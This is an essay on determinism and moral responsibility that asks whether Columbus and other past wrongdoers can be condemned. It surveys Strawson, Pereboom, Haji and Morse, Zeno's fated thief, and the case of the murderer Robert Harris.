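# Judging past wrongdoers whose actions were caused, with Columbus as the test case

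## The question and the distinctions it needs

Moral responsibility is the status that makes it fitting to praise or blame a person for an act. Causing harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will cause an explosion. That person causes the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone could be responsible if earlier causes fix everything people do. More recently, they have asked whether people are responsible for what they do when their upbringing or society gave them bad values. Both debates bear on how we judge people from the past.

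People often pass moral judgement on Christopher Columbus, the Genoese navigator who crossed the Atlantic for the Spanish crown in 1492, then governed its first Caribbean colony and shipped captive islanders to Spain for sale. Critics condemn him for the slaving and the cruelty of his rule. Defenders often answer that he was a man of the fifteenth century. The anthropologist Carol Delaney, speaking in Catholic World Report's *Don’t rush to judge Columbus, anthropologist encourages*, wants people to understand him "in the context of his time". Newspaper versions of this defence are blunter, such as Walsh's column *It Is Stupid And Unfair To Judge Historical Figures By Modern Standards*.

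### Two arguments in one phrase

"A man of his time" can stand for two quite different arguments. The general version runs like this:

1. Causes reaching back before his birth fixed everything Columbus did.
2. Nobody may condemn a person for what such causes fixed.
3. So nobody may condemn Columbus.

If the first premise is true of Columbus, that is because it is true of everyone, including his critic. An argument that clears Columbus of blame for enslaving people therefore also clears the critic of blame for condemning him unfairly, which leaves Columbus's defender with no complaint against the critic. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made the general point in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture that shaped most later work on blame. He professed not to know exactly what the thesis of determinism is, but remarked that if it is true, then "all behaviour whatever is determined in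 that sense".

The American law professor Stephen Morse argued in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994) that if causation cancels responsibility, then "all must be excused for everything", and nobody deserves praise either. Columbus would then deserve no credit for his seamanship, just as he would bear no guilt for his slaving. This should trouble his admirers. The *Boston Globe* columnist Jeff Jacoby once wrote that Columbus, for all his flaws, "was magnificent", a line he recalls in *I used to defend Columbus as 'magnificent.' I don't anymore* (2023).

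Morse offers the consequence as a refutation, but it is one only for readers who already think that some people deserve blame. Someone prepared to give up blame can accept it, and some philosophers do. Morse's other point, that having a cause is not the same as being under compulsion, is harder to answer. When a writer switches on a lamp because the room has grown dark, the darkness causes her to do it, but nobody forces her. Compulsion, for Morse, is either a physical force that moves a person's body or a dreadful choice, such as the one a prisoner faces when an interrogator threatens to torture someone the prisoner loves. In criminal law, the general version takes the form of a theory that the law excuses people because forces beyond their control caused what they did. According to *Resurrecting the Causal Theory of the Excuses*, few current theorists of criminal law support it.

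The local version is the much weaker claim that a particular upbringing or age made the wrong unusually hard to see or avoid. It may be true of one man and false of his neighbour, and evidence can refute it. Jacoby still thinks it arrogant to hold people to standards that nobody had in their day, but stopped defending Columbus after learning that Columbus's own contemporaries had condemned him. Such a discovery could not refute the general version, since those contemporaries' objections had causes too.

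"He was a product of his culture" can express either argument, which is probably why people switch between them. Morse lists being a product of one's culture, along with having a biology and a learning history, as something true of everybody. In that sense it gives Columbus no special claim. It becomes a local plea when someone adds what the culture did to him, such as keeping him from knowing a particular fact or closing off a particular choice. A rough test is whether the plea, if true, would apply equally to the person who rejects it. Morse finds selective determinism, the idea that only some behaviour has causes, wildly implausible. This counts against trying to escape the test by supposing that causes produced Columbus's conduct while his critics judge freely.

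### The main positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. A person in such a world, whether wrongdoer or judge, is a determined agent. Physicists have neither proved nor refuted the thesis. The usual reading of quantum mechanics counts against it. *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) quotes the philosopher Ted Honderich's reply that ordinary choices and actions could still be determined even if there is chance among particles.

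Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out moral responsibility. The best-known argument for it is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Incompatibilism does not settle whether determinism is true. Sofia Bonicalzi and Mario De Caro's introduction to a special issue of Argumenta (2025) uses the terms "libertarian" and "hard determinist" for two incompatibilist positions. Libertarians, in this non-political sense, believe that people have free will of a kind that determinism would exclude. Hard determinists believe that causes fix every choice and that nobody has such free will.

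Compatibilism is the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Hobbes and Hume held an early form of it. Moritz Schlick restated it in 1930, arguing that freedom is the opposite of compulsion. On his view, a man is unfree when he is in chains or held at gunpoint, but not merely because his choice has a cause.

Responsibility scepticism is the view that nobody is morally responsible in the sense that involves basic desert. Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, defines basic desert as deserving blame or praise just for what one did, apart from any good that the blame or praise may do. Sceptics need not be determinists. Many think that an act that came about partly by chance would be no more up to the agent than one that was fully caused.

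In these terms, the first premise of the general version is determinism, and the second is incompatibilism about condemnation. Libertarians reject the first premise and compatibilists reject the second. Responsibility sceptics accept something close to the conclusion, but how close depends on what "condemn" means.

### Four things that "condemn" can mean

A critic who condemns Columbus may be calling an outcome bad, calling an act wrong, blaming the man, or claiming that he deserves to suffer. People tend to make several of these judgments at once, but one can be correct without the others.

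Suppose the keeper of a sluice gate opens it and the water ruins a farm. The loss is bad whatever the reason. If opening the gate was the only way to stop the river from flooding a town, the keeper did nothing wrong. Suppose instead that no flood was coming and the keeper acted on a forged warning good enough to fool anyone. Opening the gate was then wrong, since it destroyed a livelihood for nothing, but the farmer has no grounds to blame the keeper. (Some philosophers think whether an act is wrong depends on what the agent had reason to believe; for them, a keeper delirious with fever would be a better example.) Now suppose the keeper knew there was no flood and opened the gate out of spite. The farmer may resent this, demand an explanation and expect compensation, yet still deny that the keeper deserves to suffer, in the sense that his suffering would be good in itself.

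Not everyone accepts these separations. Van Inwagen tells of a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility and who, when someone stole his books, said "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently call an act shoddy and hold that its agent was not responsible. But the story depends partly on the word "shoddy", which already criticises the person along with the deed. Saying only that an act was wrong leaves open whether the agent is to blame, since otherwise the example of the forged warning would be a contradiction.

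Sceptics reply to van Inwagen with the case of a serial killer whose brain disease removes the blame, though the killings remain morally bad. The case shows that an act can be bad even when the agent is not to blame. It is harder to show that the act can also be wrong, because of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If determined agents could never have done otherwise, it is unclear that they ought to have.

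Philosophers also disagree about whether blaming someone implies that he deserves to suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral responsibility, Gideon Rosen holds that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, while Peter Graham holds that it includes only the thought that he has violated a requirement of respect. If Rosen is right, anyone who wants no suffering will have to replace resentment with a calmer kind of blame. Pereboom describes one, in which we call wrongdoers to account to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help the wrongdoers improve. Blaming Columbus, who died in 1506, can do little to achieve these aims, though it might still teach the living something.

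So the general version is strongest against the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and against blame to the extent that blame depends on desert. It doesn't challenge the claim that enslavement was a catastrophe for the islanders, so a critic who claims only that doesn't need to answer it.

### Control and knowledge

A wrongdoer is blameworthy when it is fitting to blame them. Philosophers usually give blameworthiness two requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes. The control condition concerns whether the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge condition concerns whether the person was sufficiently aware of the act, its consequences and its moral significance. Most philosophers treat the two as distinct, though some regard knowledge as part of control.

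Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what control requires. One obvious candidate is the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this requirement in 1969 with a story about a man, Jones, who is considering an action that another man, Black, wants him to perform. Black can interfere with Jones's deliberation and will do so at the first sign of reluctance, but Jones goes ahead on his own and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. If determinism is true in the story, incompatibilists will not grant that Jones is responsible, and if it is false, Jones may have had an alternative.

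John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who side with Frankfurt, hold that people control an action when the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons, so that it could have led to a different action had the reasons been different. Actions produced by hypnosis or an irresistible urge fail this test. This kind of control varies from person to person, so a local plea can call it into question. But in a deterministic world nobody is free from all prior causes, so lacking that freedom cannot set Columbus apart from anyone.

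To illustrate the knowledge condition, suppose John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he was ignorant of a fact. If he knew it would throw Mary to the floor and saw nothing wrong with that, his ignorance was moral. Some philosophers think John is to blame only if he believed he was doing wrong. Others require only that he was aware it would hurt her, which is what made it wrong. A good deal of the case against people in the past depends on this disagreement, because a slaver could hardly have missed the suffering, even if he thought it was permissible.

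Ignorance can also be the person's own fault. If a sign above the button warned that it started the treadmill and John did not bother to read it, most philosophers would still blame him. The condition also requires less than knowledge. Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not strictly know that the powder is arsenic. But he correctly believes that it is, and he is as blameworthy as if he had known.

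### Excuses and exemptions

Philosophers divide the reasons for withholding or reducing blame into excuses and exemptions. Strawson gave examples of both, and Gary Watson later supplied the names. An excuse is a fact about a particular act that removes or reduces blame for it, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed". The excused person is still a normal member of the moral community who owes others regard, and on this occasion he did not fail to show it. An exemption is a fact about the agent that puts him outside blame altogether. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and the adult who has been "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances".

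Strawson thinks that when we exempt someone, we shift towards an "objective attitude" and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We can fight or even negotiate with him, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him. Few people who put up statues to Columbus would want to defend him in those terms. They usually want to excuse him instead, on the ground that he did not and could not see the wrong.

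On Strawson's account, determinism supplies neither kind of plea. It does not imply that everyone who injures another was ignorant of the injury or had an acceptable reason for it, which Strawson says would be a reign of "universal goodwill". Nor can it imply that everyone is abnormal, since abnormality cannot be the universal condition. Paul Russell objected in 1992 that this second step is too quick, because determinism might show that normal people lack some capacity that blame requires. The objection seems right but incomplete. It needs an argument for which capacity that is, and this returns incompatibilists and compatibilists to their old disagreement about control.

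The cases to come divide along these lines. In an old story about Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, a thief pleads that fate made him steal. If his plea is right, no one has control, including his judge. The case of Robert Harris, a murderer with a ruinous childhood, also concerns control, but the question is whether he in particular should be exempt from blame. The cases of the Renaissance popes, the ancient slaveholder and the schoolmaster who caned his pupils concern knowledge, and whether the ordinary thinking of an age can hide a wrong from the people living in it. Thomas Jefferson called slavery wrong and went on owning slaves, so he cannot plead ignorance, and any excuse must come from a lack of control. Columbus's own record involves both conditions. Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who came to denounce what other colonists did, bears on the knowledge condition because he shows how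 much a man in the same place and time could come to see.

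## Zeno's thief and the determined judge

Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC, caught a slave stealing and beat him. The slave protested that it was his fate to steal, and Zeno replied that it was also his fate to be beaten. Diogenes Laertius, in *Life of Zenon*, gives the exchange one sentence among dozens of Zeno's put-downs. Diogenes wrote some five centuries later, and someone may well have made the story up.

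The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that the Stoics believed God causes every event as part of a providential plan, so Zeno had to agree that the slave was fated to steal. But the slave applies fate only to the theft. He asks Zeno to put down the whip as if Zeno alone had a choice. If fate governs them both, the plea gives Zeno no special reason to stop.

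Saying that the beating was fated gives Zeno no reason to continue it, either. He could have said the same thing if he had caught the wrong slave or was beating this one for fun, and the slave could have said it while hitting back. Because the reply fits any beating, it cannot show that the slave deserved this one. Lecture notes for the University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196* take the story to suggest that fate is irrelevant to punishment, provided Zeno was not just being witty. But fate matters a great deal if people deserve punishment only for acts that earlier causes did not fix, and the retort does not rule that out. A few lines later, Zeno sees bruises on a friend's slave and tells the friend, "I see the footsteps of your anger." This sounds like a criticism, although on Stoic principles the friend's anger was fated too.

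In *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality*, Uschanov (2001) puts a judge in Zeno's place. If the thief pleads his appalling childhood, the judge can plead his comfortable one, and the two excuses cancel out. In another of Uschanov's examples, Charles has converted Diana to determinism. When she tells off a neighbour's boy for bouncing a basketball outside her window during her nap, Charles objects that nobody acts freely. Diana replies that, in that case, she isn't free to choose whether to tell the boy off. If Charles insists that she is, he gives up his determinism. If he says that he can't help criticising her, he loses the contrast he wanted to draw between his criticism and hers. Christmas Humphreys, a British prosecutor who later became a judge, applied the same reasoning to himself. He was a Buddhist and thought that karma had made him a prosecutor just as it had made criminals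 commit crimes.

Uschanov, a determinist, draws a stronger conclusion: if determinism is true, no philosophical theory can help us choose whether to hold someone responsible, because that choice is no more ours than any other. This goes too far, and the Stoics had already answered a similar argument. According to the Lazy Argument, if it has always been true that you will recover from an illness, there is no point in calling a doctor. Chrysippus, a later head of the school, replied that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them, so the patient recovers because he calls the doctor. In the same way, a judge's sentence may depend on how he assesses the thief's argument, even if earlier causes determined that assessment.

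So the thief would do better to plead that neither of them is free, that nobody therefore deserves to suffer, and that the beating will do no good. "I was fated to beat you" would not answer this plea, just as it would not answer a witness who said Zeno had the wrong man. Zeno would have to argue that people can deserve punishment for acts fixed by earlier causes, or that the beating serves some purpose.

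### Whether a determined judge can judge rationally

Epicurus, who taught in Athens at the same time as Zeno, thought determinists ran into trouble as soon as they argued for their view. According to a short saying that survives under his name, someone who holds that everything happens by necessity cannot criticize someone who denies it, since the denial also happens by necessity. The fragments of his treatise *On Nature* develop this point. The determinist argues with his opponent as though the opponent were responsible for talking nonsense. He may add that necessity makes him argue this way, and that necessity makes him add that, and so on without end, but he still credits himself with reasoning well and faults his opponent for reasoning badly. Epicurus may also have thought that we get our idea of ourselves as causes of our actions from watching people praise and blame. *Moral responsibility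 and development in Epicurus* (Bobzien 2006) tentatively reads a difficult passage this way.

The argument works against a determinist who blames his opponent, but less well against one who only says his opponent is mistaken, because calling a belief mistaken implies nothing about what the believer deserves. It also cannot show that determinism is false, since determinism could be true even if nobody could argue for it without contradicting himself.

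A modern version of the argument concerns belief instead of blame. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1927 that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. C. S. Lewis used a similar argument in his book *Miracles* (1947). Applied to the judge, the argument would mean that his verdict has no authority if brain chemistry and upbringing made him think the thief guilty.

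The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis in 1948 that he had confused irrational causes with causes that are merely non-rational. We have a reason to distrust a man's belief if we learn that he holds it because he is delirious, but not if we learn only that something in his brain caused it. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, and we can check both without knowing anything about the speaker's neurons. Lewis later rewrote the chapter, and Haldane withdrew his own argument in 1954.

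Suppose two judges, both determined agents, convict a man of theft. The first has watched a film of the theft and would have acquitted him if it had shown somebody else. The second has been bribed by an enemy of the accused and would have convicted whatever the film showed. Earlier causes fixed both verdicts, but only the first is evidence of who stole the purse. It matters whether the evidence is among the causes of a belief. Breaking the chain of causes would not help, because a judge whose verdicts varied at random would be a bad judge. Epicurus tried to protect freedom by supposing that atoms occasionally swerve at random, but Sedley points out in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism* that random atoms might make us "thoroughly eccentric", which is hardly the same as having free will.

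Columbus's defender therefore cannot dismiss a critic's opinions just because a modern upbringing produced them. He would have to show that it would have produced them whether or not they were correct. This is a serious worry for moral beliefs, because philosophers disagree about whether a belief about slavery can respond to moral facts at all, while we know roughly how a belief about a purse can respond to the facts. But the worry also applies to the fifteenth-century belief that slavery was permissible.

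### The argument from "ought implies can"

A determined judge, then, can get the facts right. It is harder to see how he can truly say that the thief ought to have left the purse alone. The following argument adapts one by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, which Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, and Sommers (2009), in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, both set out step by step:

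1. The past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice.
2. If so, nobody could ever have done anything other than what they did.
3. A person ought to have done something only if able to do it.
4. So no past wrongdoer ought to have acted otherwise.
5. An act is wrong if and only if the person ought not to have done it.
6. So no past act was wrong, and there have never been any wrongdoers.

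More is at stake here than in the dispute about desert, because responsibility sceptics usually hope to give up blame but keep the judgement that slavery was wrong. If this argument is sound, determinism rules out that judgement too.

Oddly, the steps rule out only the duties that people failed to fulfil. A man who kept his promise was obviously able to keep it, so the steps don't show that he had no obligation to. They therefore imply that nobody has ever violated a duty. Haji goes further, holding that an act can be right, wrong or obligatory only if the agent has a suitable kind of control over it, and that in a determined world no act is any of these.

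Much depends on what "can" means in step 3. Trakakis gives three senses, taken from Haji. In the weakest, a person can do something if he has the opportunity and the physical ability, so I cannot save a drowning child if sharks would eat me first, and a blind man cannot read a traffic sign. A stronger sense adds that success must not be strictly out of the person's control, as it would be if it depended on sheer luck or if God had settled it beforehand. The strongest also requires know-how and knowledge of the relevant facts, so someone who cannot swim, or does not realise that the child is drowning, has no duty to dive in.

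The weakest version of the principle that "ought" implies "can" requires only opportunity and physical ability, and determinism seems to remove neither. Columbus had both the opportunity and the physical ability to leave his captives on the shore. The argument needs a stronger version, on which determinism itself puts an alternative out of the agent's control, and philosophers can accept the principle without accepting that version.

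#### The compatibilist reading of "can"

Compatibilists therefore dispute step 2. In the traditional version of their view, saying that someone could have acted otherwise means that he would have done so if he had chosen to. This can be true even if earlier causes fixed his choice. For example, if Columbus had decided to sail without captives, he would have sailed without them.

Haji's objection to this relies on cases like Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black, in which a hidden controller would step in at the first sign of reluctance. Haji thinks that all determined agents are in Jones's position and would not act otherwise even if they willed to. Trakakis rightly rejects the comparison, since determinism gives us no reason to think a controller is standing by. For most determined agents, a different decision would have led to a different act.

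A more serious problem is that the conditional can be true of people who plainly cannot perform the act. Suppose a man is so terrified of water that he cannot decide to jump in. It may still be true that he would jump if he decided to. Compatibilists who want to exclude him have to add a condition on the ability to choose, such as responsiveness to reasons, and that returns them to the old dispute about control. They can still say that in one ordinary use, "he could have let them go" is true of a healthy man at liberty and false of a man in chains, and that this use may be the one that matters for obligation.

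Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, doubts that sceptics can use this answer, because they typically say that the ability relevant to free will is the ability to do otherwise given the same past and laws of nature. They therefore cannot accept a weaker ability as enough for obligation. This may hold for many sceptics, but it fits Pereboom badly. As Trakakis explains, Pereboom thinks we lack responsibility because our choices result from causes beyond our control, not because we lack alternatives. Someone with that view could consistently say that Columbus ought to have refrained, since he was able to in the compatibilist's sense, but did not deserve to suffer for failing to. Pereboom did not argue this when he set out his view in *Living without Free Will* (2001).

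#### What ordinary people think

Someone could also reject step 3. Gregg Caruso, another sceptic, has called the principle "a philosopher's invention", and psychologists have studied whether non-philosophers believe it.

In eight experiments published in 2015, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri gave participants short stories about people who were unable to do what the situation seemed to demand, such as a bystander with paralysed legs who sees a child drowning. Participants still said the person was obliged to act, and it made little difference whether the inability was physical or psychological, or brief or lasting. They were much less willing to blame the person for failing to act.

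In 2016 Vladimir Chituc, Paul Henne, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Felipe De Brigard reported three experiments about a man who has promised to meet a friend but can no longer get there in time. Most participants said he still ought to keep the promise if the delay was his fault, but not otherwise. Their judgements about what he ought to do correlated with how much they blamed him, not with whether they thought he could come.

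In 2017, Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa argued that Buckwalter and Turri's questions were ambiguous. Someone who says that the paralysed man is obliged to save the child might mean only that he would have to if he could. Morris reports that the result reversed when the three researchers repeated the experiments with clearer wording. People's judgements largely fitted the principle, "at least in cases in which the inability is not self-imposed".

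That exception would explain what Chituc and his colleagues found about the man who was late through his own fault, but it doesn't apply to determinism. Nobody arranged the past before his own birth, so a determined agent's inability, if it is one, is not self-imposed. On the current evidence, ordinary opinion probably supports step 3, but whether it supports step 2 is less clear. A paralysed man would fail however hard he tried, whereas a determined slaver would free his captives if he tried, so people may accept the principle for paralysis without thinking of determinism as an inability.

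### Giving up obligation

Haji accepts the conclusion for a determined world but does not think it rules out blame. He imagines a doctor, Deadly, who tries to murder a patient with an injection that all the evidence says will kill him. But the diagnosis was mistaken, and the injection happens to be the only cure for the disease he has. Deadly did what she ought to have done, yet she still seems blameworthy. Haji concludes that blame depends on the agent's believing that she is doing wrong and acting with that belief, even if it is false. Determined agents can have such beliefs, so they can be to blame even if nothing they do is wrong.

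This gives strange results for historical cases. A slaver with a bad conscience would be blameworthy for doing something that was not wrong, while one with a clear conscience would be blameless, however he had come by it. Trakakis objects with the example of a Nazi officer who kills a Jewish child believing it is his duty. Most people would say that the officer ought to have known better, but in a determined world Haji cannot say that either, since it is another claim about what somebody ought to have done differently.

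Haji denies that everything is permitted if nothing is forbidden, so he does not conclude that Columbus was permitted to sell people. He calls such acts amoral, meaning that they are neither permissible nor impermissible. Trakakis agrees that permission disappears along with obligation, but he also defines a permissible act as one the person has no obligation to avoid. By that definition, every act becomes permissible when all obligations disappear. To avoid this, he and Haji would have to say that permission requires control as well as the absence of a prohibition.

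### Keeping "wrong" without "ought"

Pereboom rejects step 5 of the argument. He asks us to imagine telling an animal abuser that he ought not to abuse an animal, then learning that he has a psychological condition that makes the abuse irresistible and that he could not have prevented. Pereboom feels a strong pull to admit that the "ought" judgement was false, but little pull to deny that the abuse is wrong. If he is right about the case, an act can be wrong even when the person has no obligation to refrain from it, and step 5 is false.

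Trakakis and Haji are not convinced. Obligation and wrongness belong to the same family of judgements, so it would be surprising if only one of them required control. Trakakis compares the abuser to a shark. A shark attack is terrible, but nobody says that the shark acted wrongly. The comparison is a little unfair, since the abuser, unlike a shark, may understand what he is doing and hate it. Still, a reader who is inclined to agree with Pereboom may be responding to how bad the abuse is, or to the fact that such acts are wrong when other people do them.

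It is easier to defend the claim that an act was bad than the claim that the person ought not to have done it. Pereboom holds that cheating on one's taxes can be bad even if causes fixed it and it is false that one ought not to cheat. John Humbach, a law professor, makes a similar case in *Does Hard Incompatibilism Really Abolish 'Right' and 'Wrong'?* (Humbach 2017). He is replying to *Hard Incompatibilism, and the Rejection of Moral Responsibility* (Alexander 2017), which doubts that right and wrong would survive the loss of desert. Alexander imagines a man who decides he may as well punch an annoying colleague, since nobody could deservedly blame or punish him for it. Humbach replies that if the punch is wrong, it is wrong for some independent reason, such as the harm it does. We think hurricanes are bad without blaming them, and he sees no reason why we could not see that an act is wrong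 without blaming anyone.

The sluice keeper fooled by a forged warning was an earlier example of this. Haji, however, does not mention blame when arguing that people who cannot avoid an act have no obligation to avoid it, and so do not act wrongly. The hurricane example does not help here, because a hurricane is bad without being wrong.

Trakakis suggests that we could also keep the concept of wrongness by judging acts by their foreseeable consequences, so that the agent's ability to refrain no longer matters. But most theories of that kind call an act wrong when the agent had a better option available. If a determined agent only ever has one option, whatever he does is the best he could have done, and Columbus is again blameless. The consequentialist therefore needs a sense of "available" in which a person has options he was never going to take, and the compatibilist reading of "can" would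 supply one.

### Weighing one intuition against another

Pereboom's more general defence is that Haji's premises may look obvious, but they imply that nothing Hitler ever did was wrong. He says this is so hard to believe that it counts against the premises. Anyone who accepts them, he adds, must also give up other plausible claims if the world is determined, such as the claim that it is sometimes right to do whichever available act would bring about the most good. He thinks it would be arbitrary always to give up these claims to save the premises. Trakakis judges the result a stalemate, with as much reason to accept that acts can be wrong in a determined world as to deny it.

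Sommers, who is also a sceptic about responsibility, noticed that the same method threatens Pereboom's own position. The case for scepticism needs something like the principle that agents do not deserve blame for an act if it results from processes that trace back to factors beyond their control. Philosophers support this principle largely by appeal to intuition, but it implies that Hitler did not deserve blame for anything, which is about as hard to believe as the claim that he never did wrong. If a conclusion that is hard to believe counts against Haji's premises, it should count against Pereboom's too.

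Sommers doesn't think this refutes scepticism, and expects the sceptic to win in the end, but only after more work. The two competing beliefs are that people can deserve blame and that nobody can deserve blame for what traces back beyond their control. Sommers says we should ask which belief is harder to give up, which fits better with our other well-supported beliefs, which is more useful, and which we can better explain without supposing it true. For example, an evolutionary story about why groups needed to punish cheats might explain away our belief in desert. Until someone has done this work, Sommers says, a person may find every premise of the sceptic's argument plausible and still reasonably reject its conclusion. Zeno may respond this way to the thief who tells him that nobody deserves a beating. Even if the thief's argument is good, Zeno may be more certain that thieves deserve beatings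 than he is of any of its premises. His certainty counts for less, though, if we can explain it by his interest in keeping his slaves obedient.

### Whether a forward-looking "ought" reaches the past

Sceptics often look for a use of "ought" that does not need freedom. Pereboom points out that telling people what they ought to do can change what they do. Someone deciding how to act does not know what he will decide, so more than one course seems open to him, and it makes sense to advise him even if causes have already fixed the outcome. Kuo's *Hard Determinism and the Moral 'Ought'* offers a meaning of "ought" that would suit such advice. When a lecturer on personal finance tells a television audience that one ought to keep an emergency fund, she doesn't know whether each viewer can afford to. She means that it is financially desirable. Kuo suggests that a determinist can likewise take "you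 ought to keep your promises" to mean that keeping them is morally desirable. The advice then becomes one of the causes of people's behaviour, at least for those who want to do what is good.

For acts still to come, this works fairly well. But no advice can reach Columbus, and no future is open to him from any point of view. Kuo allows that a desirability "ought" changes from a general recommendation to an actual one only when a person is in a position to act on it. On the determinist's own account, a determined agent who did something else was never in that position. So "Columbus ought to have let them go" can be neither advice nor a statement of a duty he was able to meet.

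It could still mean something weaker. It could mean that letting them go would have been far better, which can be true even if he had no alternative, just as a drought is worse than rain whether or not it could have rained. It could also mean that advising him against slaving at the time would have been good advice, since he was deliberating, did not know what he would decide, and a protest was the sort of thing that might have moved him. Or the speaker may want to discourage living people from doing the same. Critics usually intend a stronger accusation, that he failed to do something he should have done then. To make that accusation in full, they need either libertarian freedom or a compatibilist "can".

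Morris also objects to the looser "ought". If it is enough for obligation that words can influence people and that their future looks open to them, then determined agents have obligations. Morris asks why the same capacities are not also enough for responsibility and free will. The sceptic's answer has to be that desert demands more than obligation does. It may be sensible to tell a man not to steal and still cruel to hurt him solely because he stole. This seems a reasonable distinction, though Morris is right that the sceptic has to argue for it.

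### Morris on changing the meaning of "wrong"

The complaint is part of a broader charge of inconsistency. Some philosophers, including Manuel Vargas, propose to revise the ordinary idea of free will by dropping the parts that conflict with determinism and keeping the rest. Pereboom objects that this strays too far from what people mean. If we called a man morally responsible for a murder but did not mean that he deserved blame or punishment, our listeners would misunderstand us, and using the old vocabulary would make it harder to persuade them that their belief in desert is mistaken.

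Morris turns each point against Pereboom's use of "wrong". When ordinary speakers call an act wrong, Morris argues, they imply that the person ought not to have done it and is to blame. Pereboom's "wrong" implies neither. Pereboom says moral worth, as he understands it, is closer to the value we might see in a car or a work of art. Listeners would misunderstand him too. So if sceptics keep the ordinary meanings, they should give up moral language along with free will. If they may revise "wrong" because it is useful, others may revise "free will" for the same reason. Sceptics might then as well agree with Daniel Dennett, who rejected basic desert, justified punishment by its benefits, and said that people have free will because they can foresee consequences and respond to social norms.

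Sceptics can reply by disputing what "wrong" ordinarily means. Morris relies on studies in which judgements of wrongness go together with a wish to blame and punish, but two things can go together without one being part of the other's meaning. A parent can tell a two-year-old that biting is wrong without thinking that the child deserves to suffer. In Buckwalter and Turri's experiments on "ought" and "can", participants blamed people less for failing to do what they were unable to do, but still judged that they were obliged to do it. That would be odd if blame and obligation were inseparable. Chituc and his colleagues found a closer tie between the two, so the evidence is mixed, and weaker than Morris needs to claim that removing blame changes the subject.

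They can also concede that part of the quarrel is about words. Dennett and Pereboom agree that nobody deserves to suffer simply for what he did, and if they differ only over whether to call what remains "free will", the difference matters little. Pereboom can stop arguing from ordinary usage and say outright that his target is basic desert. Vargas may then keep the term "free will", provided he makes clear what he is not claiming. The objection weakens Pereboom's argument against Vargas much more than it weakens scepticism about desert.

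A third answer is to stop calling people's acts wrong and speak only of good and bad outcomes. Morris doubts that this would satisfy the sceptics he discusses, since they want to assess people and what people do. He also asks what calling something "morally good" would add to saying that people favour it, if nobody has an obligation to bring it about. The question is fair, but it can be answered without mentioning obligation, because being sold is terrible for the person sold whether or not anyone else favours it.

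## Robert Harris and the excuse of a ruinous childhood

Zeno's slave gave an excuse that would cover everyone, whereas defence lawyers usually describe what happened to a particular client. Few clients have been through as much as Robert Alton Harris, whom California executed in 1992. Gary Watson's 1987 essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" made Harris famous among philosophers.

On 5 July 1978 Harris, 25, and his brother Daniel, 18, needed a car for a bank robbery. Outside a fast-food restaurant in San Diego County they saw two 16-year-old boys, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, eating lunch in a car before a day's fishing. Harris got in with a pistol, made Mayeski drive to a canyon and promised that nobody would get hurt. The boys agreed to wait on a hill, then walk into town and report the theft. As they left, Harris shot Mayeski in the back. He chased Baker, told him to "quit crying,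 and die like a man" (Agule, *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*), and shot him four times. Then he went back and shot Mayeski in the head.

*La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (Watson 2012), the French version of the essay, reprints long passages from newspaper interviews with Harris's family and a fellow prisoner. His brother Daniel recalled that about fifteen minutes after the murders, Harris was eating the boys' hamburgers. Harris thought it would be funny if the brothers posed as policemen and told the parents that their sons were dead. In 1975 he had killed a neighbour, whom he kicked and beat for six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Harris Case*. Other men on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

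His sister Barbara told the interviewer about his childhood. Their father kicked their mother when she was six and a half months pregnant, and she gave birth to Robert that night. The father said the baby was not his. He drank, beat his children and molested his daughters. The mother came to blame Robert for her troubles, and once bloodied his nose when he tried to get close to her. At school, other children laughed at him. When he was 14, his mother left, taking his brothers and sisters but not him. He spent most of his remaining teenage years in youth prisons, where he was raped several times and twice slashed his wrists. He had wept at ten when Bambi's mother died, but as a man he tortured cats and dogs and laughed while he did it.

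Readers who know only about the murders tend to feel horror and anger. When they learn about Harris's childhood, they also feel pity, but the anger remains. Watson points out that the childhood explains how Harris became cruel without contradicting the judgement that he was cruel. He thinks we are right both to feel sorry for the boy and to be appalled by the man, but that these feelings do not add up to one coherent response to the whole life. Harris's sister Barbara felt the same conflict. She had a 16-year-old son and said she would want revenge on anyone who killed him, but she remembered her brother as a little boy asking for a kind word and could not wish him dead.

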